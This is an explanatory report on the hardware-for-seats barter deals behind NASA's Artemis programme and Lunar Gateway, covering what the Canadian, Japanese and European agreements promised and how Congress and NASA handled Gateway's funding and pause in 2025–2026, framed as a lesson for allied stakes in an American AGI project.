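# Artemis and Lunar Gateway hardware-for-seats deals, and what their cancellation risk implies for allied shares in an American AGI project

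## Artemis, Gateway and payment in hardware instead of money

Artemis is NASA's programme to send astronauts back to the Moon. Europe, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates agreed to build equipment for it, much of it for Gateway, a small space station that NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon. In return, NASA promised to fly their astronauts, with no money changing hands. On 24 March 2026, eight days before the first of those flights launched, NASA announced that it would pause Gateway "in its current form" and turn to building a base on the lunar surface.

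What happens to a partner that has paid in hardware when the United States drops the project? Would an ally face the same risk if it bought into an American project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people?

The partners are still assessing their losses from Gateway's cancellation. *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy* (Jones, 2026) reported in June that the cancellation had exposed how far Europe's space plans depend on American decisions. *NASA updates Moon Base CLPS program as Canada weighs Canadarm3’s future* (Boucher, 2026) reported in November that Canada was still deciding what to do with its $1.68 billion stake.

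### The capsule, the station and the seats

The name Artemis dates from 2019, but some of the hardware is older. Work on Orion, the capsule that carries the crew, began in 2006 as part of Constellation, an earlier plan to return to the Moon, and continued after the Obama administration cancelled Constellation in 2010. NASA's Office of Inspector General, which audits the agency, projected in *NASA’s Partnerships with International Space Agencies for the Artemis Campaign* (2023) that NASA would spend $93 billion on Artemis between fiscal years 2012 and 2025. The high cost gave NASA a reason to want partners, and a 2017 White House directive had told it to find commercial and international ones.

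The Orion spacecraft cannot fly without its European service module, which sits behind the cabin and provides air, water, electricity, temperature control and propulsion for the main manoeuvres in deep space. The European Space Agency (ESA), an organisation of 23 member states, supplies the module, and Airbus assembles it in Bremen with companies from 13 of those states. NASA first flew Orion with this module in November 2022, without a crew. Artemis II followed on 1 April 2026, carrying three Americans and the Canadian Jeremy Hansen on a ten-day trip around the Moon. ESA's *Europa impulsa la misión Artemis II a la Luna* (2026) celebrates the module's role in that flight but concedes that no European was on board. NASA now plans a test in Earth orbit for Artemis III in 2027 and a Moon landing for Artemis IV.

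Gateway was to be about one-sixth the size of the International Space Station. NASA chose a near-rectilinear halo orbit for it, a long, narrow loop around the Moon whose far end lies tens of thousands of miles from the surface. When NASA signed its agreement with Canada, it described the station as a meeting point where astronauts would arrive in Orion and board a commercially built lander to the surface. Gateway would also host experiments and let NASA test equipment for a voyage to Mars, including spacecraft systems that must run for long periods on their own.

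A landing did not strictly require any of this. In the plan that the NASA Office of Inspector General set out in January 2023, Orion would dock directly with the lander on the first landing mission, and crews would start using Gateway only on the next one. American companies were building the first two parts of the station, Maxar the power and propulsion element and Northrop Grumman a small habitat called HALO. At the time, NASA hoped to launch both in late 2024, a European habitat called I-Hab in 2027, and Canada's robotic arm and a European refuelling module in 2028. None of these had launched by the time of the pause.

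The partners were to get seats in return for their share of the work. A seat is a commitment by NASA to carry one of the partner's astronauts on one mission. The commitment is a loose one. In a 2024 arrangement with Japan, NASA promises "reasonable efforts" and keeps control of the timing ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024).

ESA signed first, in October 2020, and at the time described the exchange as three flights to Gateway in return for station modules and at least two Orion service modules. Canada and Japan followed that December with the contributions listed in NASA's *Gateway International Partners*, though NASA did not announce Japan's seat until November 2022. In January 2024 NASA added the United Arab Emirates, whose space centre in Dubai agreed to provide the airlock. Japan also agreed in April 2024 to supply a pressurised rover, a vehicle in which astronauts can live and work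 on the lunar surface. MEXT (2024), the Japanese science ministry, described the deal as the first arrangement for a Moon landing that the United States had signed with any international partner.

| Partner | Contribution | Seats promised |
|---|---|---|
| Europe (ESA) | I-Hab living quarters, refuelling module with windows, communications link to the lunar surface, at least two Orion service modules | Three, to Gateway |
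| Canada | Canadarm3 robotic arm and the fittings for it on the station's modules | Two: one on Artemis II, one to Gateway |
| Japan, for Gateway | Life support, batteries, thermal control and cameras for I-Hab | One, to Gateway |
| Japan, for the surface | Pressurised rover | Two, to the lunar surface |
| United Arab Emirates | Airlock for crew and experiments | One, to Gateway |

Six of these nine seats were for trips to Gateway. Cancelling the station would therefore deprive most partners of both a use for their hardware and a destination for their astronauts.

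### How barter works

In a barter, space agencies exchange goods or services without paying each other. For the Orion service module, ESA and NASA first agree on what each will provide. ESA's member governments then fund ESA, ESA pays Airbus, and Airbus and its suppliers do the work in Europe. ESA delivers the finished module to NASA, which attaches it to the capsule and flies it. In return, NASA provides a service of the agreed value, which can be the launch of a European payload, relief from a bill ESA would otherwise owe, or a seat for an ESA astronaut.

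ESA distinguishes barter from ordinary cooperation, in which each partner adds a piece to a joint project. In barter, each partner receives something it would otherwise have had to provide for itself. Gateway combined the two, because Europe was adding modules to a station it would share and also earning flights it had no means of making alone.

Governments have reason to like paying in hardware, because the money stays at home. *No Exchange of Funds*, a 1999 review of ESA's early barters by two agency officials, Veldhuyzen and Grifoni, put the extra work for European industry at more than 300 million euros. In one example, NASA wanted a Super Guppy, an outsized cargo aircraft, to move large station parts between its centres. ESA negotiated the price with Airbus and paid it, and in return NASA carried 450 kilograms of European cargo on the Space Shuttle. Every euro ESA spent went to a European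 company, which a minister can defend in parliament far more easily than a transfer to the US Treasury.

Veldhuyzen and Grifoni also valued the certainty of a barter, which fixed Europe's side of the bargain in advance when NASA's future charges for launches and laboratory space were hard to predict. They counted changing political conditions among the risks that made a firm commitment attractive. With hindsight that looks optimistic, because a barter protects a partner from a higher price for the service but not from losing the service altogether.

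The drawback of barter is that it leaves no stated price. The negotiators form a view of what each side's contribution is worth, but they announce only what will be exchanged. NASA's terms with Canada were a robotic arm for two flights, with no value stated for either. What the arm costs Canada to build differs from what it is worth to NASA, and neither is the price of a seat.

The International Space Station shows how agencies settle debts without prices. In 1998 ESA agreed to build two cupolas, small modules with windows all round, in exchange for NASA carrying five European payloads. A year later, before anyone had signed, NASA told ESA to drop the second cupola. The agencies left NASA's side of the deal almost unchanged, so ESA owed NASA for a cupola it would never build. They cleared the debt in July 2002 in an amendment to a different barter. By then ESA had taken on extra work on two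 other station modules at NASA's request. NASA dropped its claim over the cupola, released ESA from most of an order for refrigerators, and added a credit for astronaut training, ten lockers and ten drawer units.

This is a sensible way to keep accounts between two agencies that expect to continue working together, since they can carry any imbalance into the next agreement. It works much less well for a partner whose project has just ended, because that partner has no invoice and must negotiate from scratch over what it should receive instead.

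ESA encountered this problem early. In 1999 it joined NASA's X-38 project, a prototype for a vehicle that would bring station crews home in an emergency. ESA contributed hardware, software and engineers, and regarded the work as the forerunner of a barter on the operational vehicle. On 12 August 2002, three weeks after the settlement over the cupola, NASA told ESA that it had terminated the X-38 and intended to terminate the agreement too. ESA acknowledges in its own account of these deals that barter makes each party dependent on the other's programme. Its example of the danger is delay, a milder problem than the one that arose in 2026.

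### From station running costs to seats on Artemis

Seats on Artemis grew out of the problem of covering the International Space Station's running costs. The United States, Japan, Europe and Canada share "common system operations costs", which include transporting crew and cargo to their part of the station. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, NASA bears 76.6 percent, Japan 12.8, Europe 8.3 and Canada 2.3, with each share matching the partner's use of the station's resources. The foreign partners cover their shares by performing some of the common work themselves or supplying something else of equal worth, rather than by paying NASA money.

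Europe first paid with cargo ships. ESA's *International Space Station gets a boost from Europe* set out a plan for nine flights of the Automated Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed freighter launched on Europe's own Ariane 5 rocket, to cover the 8.3 percent over ten years. Only five flew. Paying in kind still required real spending. SpaceNews reported that the toughest argument at ESA's ministerial conference in November 2008 was over a proposal to spend 1.376 billion euros on the station between 2009 and 2012, mainly to build four of the freighters.

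With the freighter's retirement approaching, ESA needed another way to cover its share of the station's costs. In 2012 it agreed to adapt the freighter's design into a service module for Orion, and NASA agreed to count the modules towards that share. This was the first time NASA had put a foreign partner's system on the critical path of one of its crewed programmes, so a late module would delay the mission.

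Europe later traded the same product for seats. ESA and NASA have agreed on six service modules. According to European Spaceflight's *ESA Chief Responds to Proposed NASA Budget Cuts*, the first three and one of the next three go towards station costs, while the other two, together with Europe's Gateway modules, count towards the three flights. The two agencies revised the still-running station barter again around the start of 2026, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Strikes New Deal with NASA for Its CSOC Commitments*, so that Europe can cover part of its remaining share with a new service for bringing cargo back to Earth.

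Gateway partners still pay in kind, but their agreements no longer use percentages. Under what the NASA Office of Inspector General calls a capabilities approach, a partner supplies a defined item, the parties fix its value at the outset, and NASA has no standing duty to fly that partner's astronauts beyond the agreed flights. This benefits both sides because it avoids much of the accounting and leaves neither with an open-ended bill.

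The timing also changed, which I think matters more to a partner's risk than the accounting. A partner in the International Space Station pays its share of the running costs while its astronauts and experiments are using the station. If the station closed tomorrow, the partner would already have received most of what it paid for. A Gateway partner spends for years before it receives anything, and its seats come near the end, although Canada's flight on Artemis II was an exception. A longer gap between the spending and the seat means the partner has more to lose if NASA changes its plans.

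Economists call this a stranded investment, meaning spending on something that loses most of its value when the project behind it ends. How much it loses depends on whether anyone else can use what was built. Payload's *With Artemis Changes, Europe is Left Holding the Bag* surveyed the European suppliers in the week of the pause and found wide differences. Redwire thought its docking mechanism for I-Hab might be usable in low Earth orbit. Equipment designed for weightlessness had no obvious use in a base on the lunar surface. Europe had put hundreds of millions of euros into this work. Airbus, one of the main contractors, formally learned of the pause by watching NASA's presentation.

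A foreign partner has little influence over how such a decision is made. Every year the president sends Congress a budget request, which has no force until Congress appropriates the money. The May 2025 request proposed ending Gateway and retiring Orion after Artemis III. Congress instead approved $2.6 billion for Gateway, as Payload reported, but NASA still announced the pause.

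## What the Gateway agreements promised and what they left open

The United States made separate Gateway agreements with its main partners, Europe, Canada and Japan. Only Canada's promised a seat on a named mission as well as a seat to the station. The text that the Government of Canada (2023) published in its treaty series required NASA to make an effort to build Gateway and fly two Canadians, and to consult Canada if it changed course. It did not require NASA to succeed, and it gives Canada no automatic right to go to court if NASA stops trying.

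### An extension of the space station treaty

Gateway's legal basis is the 1998 agreement on the International Space Station between the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and the participating ESA countries, rather than a treaty of its own. The 1998 agreement allowed the partners to add to the station later, and Gateway's negotiators relied on that provision. In Article 2 of their Gateway agreement, the United States and Canada treat a station in lunar orbit as "an addition and sharing of evolutionary capability" to the one in Earth orbit. Japan's agreement has the same wording.

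This was a stretch, but it avoided a new treaty negotiation. The older treaty's rules on liability, data exchange, and jurisdiction over hardware and astronauts carried over to Gateway. The station partners' reason for choosing a treaty also bears on cancellation. They wanted governments to endorse the project explicitly because each party faced costs of billions of dollars over many years, according to *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* (2014), an article from the International Institute of Space Law. In the mid-1980s they had relied only on memoranda between agencies.

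Gateway's negotiators replaced the station treaty's main paragraphs on funding with their own. They also added another way for the United States to end its Gateway agreement with Canada. Under Article 24.3, a US withdrawal from the station treaty counts as ending that agreement too.

The link to the station also determines who has rights under the agreement. Article 3.1 limits the term "Gateway partners" to members of the station partnership, and the agreement creates no rights for anyone else. The United Arab Emirates is not a station partner, so anything NASA owes it must come from a separate arrangement between the two.

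### What NASA agreed to do

NASA's main promise, in Article 7.1, is to "use reasonable efforts to carry out" a long list of responsibilities. NASA was to manage the whole programme, supply the power module and the first living quarters, train Canadian astronauts, and launch the Canadian robotic arm and deliver it to the station. A party that owes reasonable efforts must try in earnest, but failure alone is not a breach. The agreement does not define the phrase, so NASA is the first judge of how much effort is reasonable when costs rise or a mission slips. Canada's duties carry the same qualification.

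NASA was to provide Canada with "one crew opportunity on Artemis II" and "one crew opportunity to the Gateway", with timing that took account of Canadian milestones, "program constraints, and crew flight availability". Neither seat had a date. Artemis II could fly without Gateway, so Jeremy Hansen was still able to go around the Moon just after NASA paused the station. The other seat has lost its destination, and the agreement gives Canada no right to exchange it for a flight somewhere else. Article 1.4 limits the agreement to Gateway and covers missions beyond it only where they use the station.

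Article 14.6 looks firmer because NASA "shall provide transportation for crew to and from the Gateway", with no mention of reasonable efforts. But NASA may choose the vehicle, and the duty depends on the station existing. A panel with a representative from every partner chooses the crew. Canada can propose a candidate, but if the panel cannot agree, its NASA chair decides.

The programme's main management boards work in the same way. They aim for consensus, and if they can't reach it, the NASA chair decides. A partner can appeal to a higher board, which NASA also chairs. But a board may not change a party's commitments "without the Party's consent", so a NASA chair could not delete Canada's seat at a meeting. This protection does not cover decisions the US government makes outside the boards, such as a president's proposal to end the programme or an administrator's order to stop work on it.

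A partner could not count on the list of parts or the schedule either. The governments agreed that the parts were "subject to change", and the dates of 2023 for the first module in lunar orbit and 2026 for Canada's arm were only targets. Both the Canadian and Japanese texts assign the airlock to Russia. But in October 2020, before either partner signed, SpaceNews reported that Russia's space chief, Dmitry Rogozin, thought Gateway "too U.S.-centric" and expected Russia not to take part on a large scale.

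Article 4.1 would be a better starting point for a Canadian lawyer. In it, both parties "are committed to the creation of the Gateway", which is the closest the agreement comes to a promise that the station will be built.

### Money

Each side pays for its own work. Under Article 17.2, each party's ability to meet its obligations is "subject to its funding procedures and the availability of appropriated funds". American law forbids federal agencies to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, so NASA could hardly have signed without such a clause. The clause also protects Canada, whose Parliament might decline to pay.

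This clause does not make the entire agreement optional, because each party also undertook "to make reasonable efforts to obtain approval for funds" and to notify and consult the other promptly if funding problems arose.

Congress voted money for Gateway, so NASA cannot easily claim that it lacked funds. The White House's request in May 2025 to end the programme is hard to reconcile with a duty to seek funding for it. Canada has a reasonable argument that this request breached Article 17.2, months before the pause. The United States could reply that a president may set priorities under American "funding procedures", and that Congress's vote made up for any failure to request the money. Both readings are plausible, and nobody has authority under the agreement to decide between them.

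### Changing the plan or leaving

The agreement has separate rules for a party that changes its role in Gateway and a party that leaves. If NASA changes its participation in a way that significantly affects Canada's ability to do its part, Article 24.4 requires the two to consult in order to "minimize the negative impact of the modification". The consultations must include "appropriate recognition" by NASA of the work Canada has already done.

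Under Article 24.5, either party can end the agreement on one year's written notice, without giving a reason. If the United States does so, NASA must consult Canada and "endeavor to minimize any negative impact", which "may include" finding another joint project that uses the Canadian contribution.

Neither route obliges NASA to pay for hardware it no longer wants. The closest the text comes to compensation is "appropriate recognition", which could mean credit towards another seat, a role in a new project or little more than an acknowledgement. The wording is stronger for Canada if NASA changes its plans, because NASA must then recognise past work, whereas after a full American termination it need only try to limit the harm. Since NASA described its decision as a pause of Gateway "in its current form", Canada has good reason to treat the decision as a modification.

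The exit terms are also lopsided. If Canada leaves, it must hand over any hardware the programme needs, in whatever condition, along with drawings, software, spares and tooling. The two sides then discuss recognition for what Canada has transferred. The United States does not have to hand over anything if it leaves. Canada's obligation makes sense if the United States stays, because the remaining partners would still need a robotic arm. The drafters made no provision for the other partners to continue without NASA.

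Under Article 5.3, each party owns what it contributes, so Canada can look for another use for the arm. But Article 19.4 lets a partner use the other side's goods and marked proprietary or export-controlled data "exclusively for the purposes of the MOU", meaning the Gateway agreement, and requires the partner to return or dispose of them when the work is over. This rule still applies if the agreement is terminated. A partner would therefore need American permission to adapt a design for another mission if part of that design depends on restricted American data.

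### How the three agreements compare

Japan accepted almost the same terms as Canada on funding, disputes and termination, but obtained a weaker promise of seats. Its agreement refers only to crew opportunities "as mutually agreed, under other arrangements". Japan's one seat to Gateway appears in a later *Implementing Arrangement* between the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science, and Technology (MEXT) and NASA. The arrangement states that it is "not an international agreement" and creates no rights or obligations under international law. It also says that NASA "will" provide the seat, where the main agreement uses "shall". Officials commonly choose "will" over "shall" when they do not intend to create a legal duty.

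ESA describes Europe's agreement as a "legally binding framework". SpaceQ, a Canadian space news site, obtained the agreement's 23 articles through an American freedom of information request. The United States Department of State's *Space* (2020), the official printing, records that the agreement took effect on the day of the final signature. A NASA spokesperson told SpaceNews that it did not set missions or dates for Europe's three seats or cover flights to the lunar surface. She also described it as part of a package with Canada's and Japan's agreements, so its terms on funding and exit are probably close to theirs.

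| | Europe | Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| American party | NASA | US government | NASA |
| Dates of signature, 2020 | 22 and 27 October | 12 and 15 November | 28 and 31 December |
| Entry into force | 27 October 2020 | 21 December 2022 | 31 December 2020 |
| Seats | Three to Gateway | One on Artemis II, one to Gateway | One to Gateway |
| Document promising the seats | Binding agreement | Binding agreement | Non-binding arrangement |

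Canada's agreement took two years to enter into force because each government first had to complete its own procedures. Canada's procedures included passing the *Civil Lunar Gateway Agreement Implementation Act* (Government of Canada, 2022), which received royal assent in June 2022 and came into force that October.

Canada's Act of Parliament on the Gateway gave NASA more assurance that Canada would meet its obligations, but it did not make Canada's seat more secure. Its stated purpose is "to fulfil Canada's obligations under the Agreement". It lets a minister order people to produce information, prohibits them from disclosing confidential documents, and requires anyone holding restricted Gateway goods or data to return or destroy them at the end of the work. No section gives the Canadian government or a Canadian contractor a claim against the United States, and Canada's Parliament could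 not have imposed duties on NASA in any case.

According to the Act, the parties entered into the agreement on 15 December 2020, but the treaty's signature blocks are dated 12 November for Lisa Campbell, president of the Canadian Space Agency, and 15 November for Jim Bridenstine, NASA's administrator. The signature blocks are better evidence of when the agreement was signed. The December date may reflect the public announcement that month. The discrepancy doesn't matter, because the agreement took effect only when the two governments had notified each other that their procedures were complete.

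### Following a claim to its end

Suppose that Canada writes to NASA after the pause and asks for its flight to Gateway.

Canada would rely on the seat clause in Article 7.1. NASA would presumably reply that there is no Gateway to fly to and that it owed only reasonable efforts. Canada could make a good case that an agency that had the money and chose to stop did not make a reasonable effort. NASA might then argue that its duty concerns how it runs the programme, not whether the United States continues it, since either party is free to leave. Canada could point out that leaving requires a year's written notice and that the duties remain until the notice expires.

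Even if Canada won this argument, it is unclear what it would gain. A seat on a flight to a station that does not exist is useless, so Canada would want a different one, perhaps to the lunar surface, but the agreement does not entitle it to a substitute. The parties would have to amend the text under Article 22 or sign a new arrangement, and both require American consent. Canada can still insist on the consultation in Article 24.4, with recognition of its work on the arm.

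If the talks went badly, Canada could pursue the dispute under Article 21. Canadian and American officials on the programme's boards would try to settle it, starting at the working level and rising to the top board. If they failed, it would go to the NASA administrator and the president of the Canadian Space Agency. At every stage, Canada could win only if NASA agreed that it had been wrong.

If the agency heads cannot settle a dispute, the parties turn to the station treaty, whose English text appears in *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998), published in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch official treaty series. Article 23 provides for consultations between governments. If those fail, the governments concerned may use conciliation, mediation or arbitration, but only in a form they agree on. Canada therefore cannot force the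 United States into arbitration. It also could not simply go to the International Court of Justice, because the United States ended its general acceptance of that court's jurisdiction in 1986.

If Washington consented to arbitration, it could also defend itself with the Gateway agreement's cross-waiver of liability, which is carried over from the station treaty. Under the waiver, partners give up claims against each other for damage arising from station activities. It is mainly used to stop partners suing one another after an accident, and it is uncertain whether it would also defeat a claim over a cancelled programme.

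In practice, Canada would have to negotiate over its claim, as Europe set out to do. Josef Aschbacher, ESA's director general, told AFP after the pause that he would "need to sit down" with NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman. According to The Standard's *Europe to negotiate with NASA on lunar missions*, he wanted to work out how Europe could use its Gateway seats for missions to the lunar surface instead. He did not say that Europe was entitled to the exchange.

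### Do consultation and reputation bind NASA anyway?

Space agencies do not expect to sue one another, so legal enforceability may be the wrong test of what these agreements are worth. The argument for them is that NASA has to keep working with the same few partners. The space station partnership has lasted more than two decades under a treaty with a similar funding condition and no compulsory arbitration. If NASA abandoned its commitments to Canada and offered nothing in their place, later partners would ask for more at the outset or build something of their own. Marco Ferrazzani, who led the negotiations for ESA, described the Gateway agreement as "a genuine partnership", and the opening article of the Canadian agreement contains the same phrase.

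On this view, a binding text is useful even when the duty in it is conditional. Canada's agreement puts its second flight in writing, so a later NASA administrator cannot treat it as a favour. It also guarantees Canada a hearing, if necessary with the head of NASA. The notice period gives a partner a year to slow its spending and look for other uses for its hardware. Canada can also accuse the United States of breaking an international agreement, a more serious complaint than saying NASA has changed its mind. Japan cannot make that accusation about its Gateway seat, because the document that promises the seat disclaims any legal obligation.

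These advantages are real but limited. The duty to consult covers governments and agencies but not their suppliers, so it did not entitle Airbus to advance warning of the pause. A good working relationship is no guarantee either, as ESA learned from the X-38.

The larger weakness is that the agreement contains no figure, formula or minimum against which Canada could measure an offer. NASA has to consult Canada, and concern for its reputation gives it reason to offer something, but neither determines how much. That depends on what NASA still wants from each partner, so two partners with nearly identical clauses could receive very different settlements.

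## How Washington cancelled Gateway, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 the White House proposed ending Gateway. Congress funded it that July, and NASA stopped it the following March. The partners had no vote in any of these decisions. The funding was law, but an agency has several ways to stop work that Congress has funded.

| Date | Who acted | Decision | Sum | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | White House | Asked to end Gateway | $304 million to close it out | None without Congress |
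| 4 July 2025 | Congress and president | Funded Gateway | $2.6 billion | Law |
| 23 January 2026 | Congress and president | Passed NASA's regular 2026 budget | $24.4 billion for all of NASA | Law |
| 24 March 2026 | NASA | Paused Gateway and announced a Moon base | About $20 billion for the base over seven years | Agency policy, with no new money |
| 3 April 2026 | White House | Proposed moving Gateway's money to the base | The same $2.6 billion | None without Congress |
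| April 2026 | NASA | Ordered Northrop Grumman to stop work on HALO | Contract worth $1.9 billion | Binding on the contractor |
| May 2026 | House Appropriations Committee | Backed the base in its 2027 bill | $24.4 billion for all of NASA | None until enacted |

### The White House asks to end the station

The May 2025 request would have cut NASA's yearly budget from $24.8 billion to $18.8 billion but increased funding for human exploration. The Congressional Research Service's *NASA Appropriations and Authorizations* (2025) puts the exploration request at $8.3 billion, up from $7.7 billion, including $864 million for a new programme of commercial infrastructure for the Moon and Mars. The administration had enough money for Gateway but wanted to spend it on other programmes.

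The White House's 2026 budget request proposed to retire Orion and the Space Launch System (SLS), the heavy rocket that launches it, after Artemis III. NASA would then buy flights from American companies and send crews straight to the lunar surface. Spaceflight Now's *Proposed 24 percent cut to NASA budget eliminates key Artemis architecture* (2025) quotes the White House calling this "a more sustainable, cost-effective approach to lunar exploration". According to the budget text in Universe Today's *The White House Releases its 2026 Budget Request for NASA*, SLS cost $4 billion per launch and was 140 percent over budget.

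The newsletter Moon Monday reported a request for $304 million to close Gateway in an orderly way during 2026. NASA would wind up its contracts while companies and foreign partners looked for other uses for the hardware. Moon Monday took this to mean that the partners would have to work out for themselves what to do with parts they had already built. But the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) puts the Gateway request at $854.5 million, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to close the programme.

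### Congress pays for it

Congress answered with a reconciliation law, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. Spaceflight Now's *Republican-backed reconciliation bill passes, includes funding for ISS, Artemis programs* reports that President Trump signed it on 4 July 2025. It gave NASA almost $10 billion on top of its regular budget, including $2.6 billion for Gateway and $4.1 billion for SLS flights on Artemis IV and V. SpaceQ's *U.S. Congress Passes Big Beautiful Bill with Funding for the Gateway* said Canadians could thank Ted Cruz, a Canadian-born Texas senator, for taking the lead.

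Congress tried to make sure that NASA would spend the Gateway money. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 40005* (2025), required NASA to obligate at least $750 million for Gateway in each of the fiscal years 2026, 2027 and 2028, which means committing it, usually by signing a contract. NASA had to obligate all of the money by the end of September 2029.

The provision also directed NASA to pursue a general goal in American space law through the programme then known as Gateway, as described in a 2022 Act. That Act, reproduced in a note to the U.S. Code's *Vision for space exploration* section, calls for "an outpost in orbit around the Moon", so a base on the ground would not qualify. The outpost must be able to house astronauts from time to time and serve as a staging point for missions to several places on the lunar surface.

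NASA's regular budget for 2026 became law on 23 January in the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 119–74* (2026). Congress rejected almost all of the proposed cuts and gave $2.9 billion to the part of the exploration budget that covers Gateway, landers and spacesuits. The Congressional Research Service lists no separate amount for Gateway, so the station's explicit protection came from the July law.

### NASA stops the work

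Jared Isaacman became NASA's administrator in December 2025, the same month Trump signed an executive order calling for a lasting American presence on the Moon. On 27 February 2026 Isaacman dropped the planned upgrade of SLS, which included a more powerful upper stage and an adapter for carrying extra cargo beneath Orion. NASA had planned to deliver Europe's I-Hab module on the upgraded SLS in 2028, so the decision left the module without a rocket almost a month before NASA announced the Gateway pause.

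The announcement came on 24 March at NASA's Ignition event. Instead of the station, NASA would build a base near the Moon's south pole, which Baird's *Moon Base* (2026) describes as humanity's first lunar outpost. NASA planned to spend about $20 billion on the base over seven years, plus $6 billion on robotic deliveries over ten years, according to NASA documents cited in the Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026). Moon Monday's *Ignition, not yet liftoff, of NASA's ambitious Artemis Moonbase plan* put the cost of the whole project at more than $30 billion. At its peak, the base would house four astronauts for a month at a time.

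Under one programme, NASA pays companies to deliver cargo to the Moon, and it wants ten robotic landings a year from 2027. That schedule is ambitious, because companies attempted four landings in the programme's first seven years and only one was a complete success.

Isaacman said he had a "no surprises" philosophy, and he had held many discussions with American industry and Congress since taking office, but foreign partners heard much less. ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, said on the Thursday before the event that nobody had yet briefed him on the plans. ESA had posted a new "blueprint" for Gateway only the week before. Payload contacted Airbus, which had learned of the pause from the presentation, and TTTech, which supplied network electronics for the station and expected to learn more over "the coming weeks and months".

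Isaacman also said that the pause "should not really surprise anyone". The White House had indeed asked to end Gateway ten months earlier. But Congress had since passed a law to fund the station until 2028, and a partner that relied on that law had good reason to keep building.

### How an agency can stop a project that Congress has funded

Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, an administration that dislikes the purpose of funding must ask Congress to withdraw the money and cannot just refuse to spend it. NASA could instead try to change what the money was for.

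One way was to redefine Gateway. In July 2025 Congress cited the general goal of a sustained human presence "in cis-lunar space or on the Moon", which a surface base clearly serves. NASA could therefore present the base as a new form of the Gateway programme, with the same staff and money and some of the same technology. The administration's language suggests this approach. Isaacman paused Gateway "in its current form", and the House Science Committee describes the 2027 budget request as turning Gateway into "a foundation for a future Moon base". The committee's paper lists $750 million of the July 2025 money as requested for Gateway in 2027, then notes that the Gateway programme is no longer in the request.

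The weakness in this argument is that Congress set the means, an outpost in orbit, as well as the goal. A lawyer for NASA could stress that the law refers to the programme "known, as of the date of the enactment", as Gateway, which might allow for later changes. That reading is strained, because the provision goes on to say what the programme is.

NASA could also seek to reprogramme the money, which means moving it to another activity after Congress has appropriated it. Agencies routinely do this with smaller sums, usually after notifying the appropriations committees, but they have far less freedom when Congress has written an amount and a purpose into law. The White House seems to have accepted this. Its April 2026 request "allows the agency to work with Congress to repurpose" the $2.6 billion for the base and other priorities, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Trump FY2027 NASA Budget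 Supports Moon Missions, But Cuts Everything Else*. The Planetary Society also thought that shifting existing funds to the new plans would require Congress's approval. On 24 March, NASA therefore still needed Congress's agreement to use the money as it wanted.

NASA could stop paying for work on the station without that agreement. In April it sent Northrop Grumman a stop-work order for HALO. Such an order suspends a contract without ending it. The main legal limit on this kind of delay was the yearly minimum of $750 million. NASA's budget tables assigned $1.1 billion of the Gateway money to fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. Whether NASA met the minimum depends partly on what it counts as Gateway. The provision sets no penalty for falling short and gives foreign partners no right to enforce it.

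Congress also learned late how NASA was spending its money. Agencies are supposed to submit a spending plan within 45 days of an appropriation, but the White House budget office has to approve it first. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Science Committee Opposes Cuts in NASA's FY2027 Budget Request* reports that NASA's plan for fiscal 2025 reached Congress six months after the year ended. When Isaacman testified on 22 April 2026, the fiscal 2026 plan was about six weeks late and still under review. Such delays help an agency that wants to end a project, because by the time Congress can establish that money has gone unspent, the contractor may have moved its engineers to other work.

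### Congress moves towards the base

NASA lacked clear permission to pause Gateway, but Congress could still grant it later, and leading members were already moving in NASA's direction. On 4 March, three weeks before the pause, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a bill that directs NASA to build a Moon base "as soon as practicable". It was an authorization bill, which sets policy but provides no money, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026). The Spokesman-Review found only one mention of Gateway in the bill, a requirement for NASA to update Congress on the station's status. The bill would also let the administrator "repurpose, reprogram, reconfigure, or reassign existing programs" for Artemis. Cruz, who had led the effort to fund Gateway eight months earlier, was one of the bill's two lead sponsors.

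In the House, the main fight was over NASA's total budget. The White House had again proposed a 23 percent cut, and Aerospace America reported that members of both parties attacked it at the April hearing. George Whitesides, a Democrat and former NASA chief of staff, called it "dead on arrival". Members also asked Isaacman why he had cancelled Gateway, but the hearing lasted about four hours and covered many other subjects.

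The House Appropriations Committee rejected the cut in May. The committee approved $24.4 billion for NASA and strongly supported a permanent outpost on the Moon as soon as 2030, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The Planetary Society's *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill* concluded that the base now had "explicit congressional backing". The committee also prohibited NASA from moving money out of SLS until a commercial alternative had proved at least as capable. SpacePolicyOnline's highlights of the bill include no such protection for Gateway.

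These were committee votes and did not change the law. The Senate and House committees had approved authorization bills that differed significantly, and the appropriations bill still had to pass both chambers. But the votes show how little resistance NASA faced. Only Congress could have forced the agency to follow the July law, and the committees with the most influence over NASA preferred the base.

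SLS shows that Congress can protect a programme when the agency has a use for it. The White House had wanted to retire the rocket after Artemis III, but the July law paid for two more flights. Isaacman now plans to use both for Moon landings in 2028, and he credits the July money with making his new schedule possible. The same law did not save Gateway, which had no place in that schedule.

### What NASA did with the American modules

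HALO, the small American habitat, was the more troubled of Gateway's first two modules. NASA's Office of Inspector General describes its history in *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026), a memorandum on four Artemis projects that NASA had cancelled or planned to repurpose. In 2021 NASA gave Northrop Grumman a fixed-price contract for delivery in May 2025, bringing the combined value to $1.3 billion, including $337 million for earlier work. In September 2024 NASA agreed instead to reimburse the company's costs and pay a fee on top, which raised the value to $1.8 billion and moved delivery to October 2026. By the time of the stop-work order, the contract was worth $1.9 billion and Northrop Grumman expected to deliver in July 2028.

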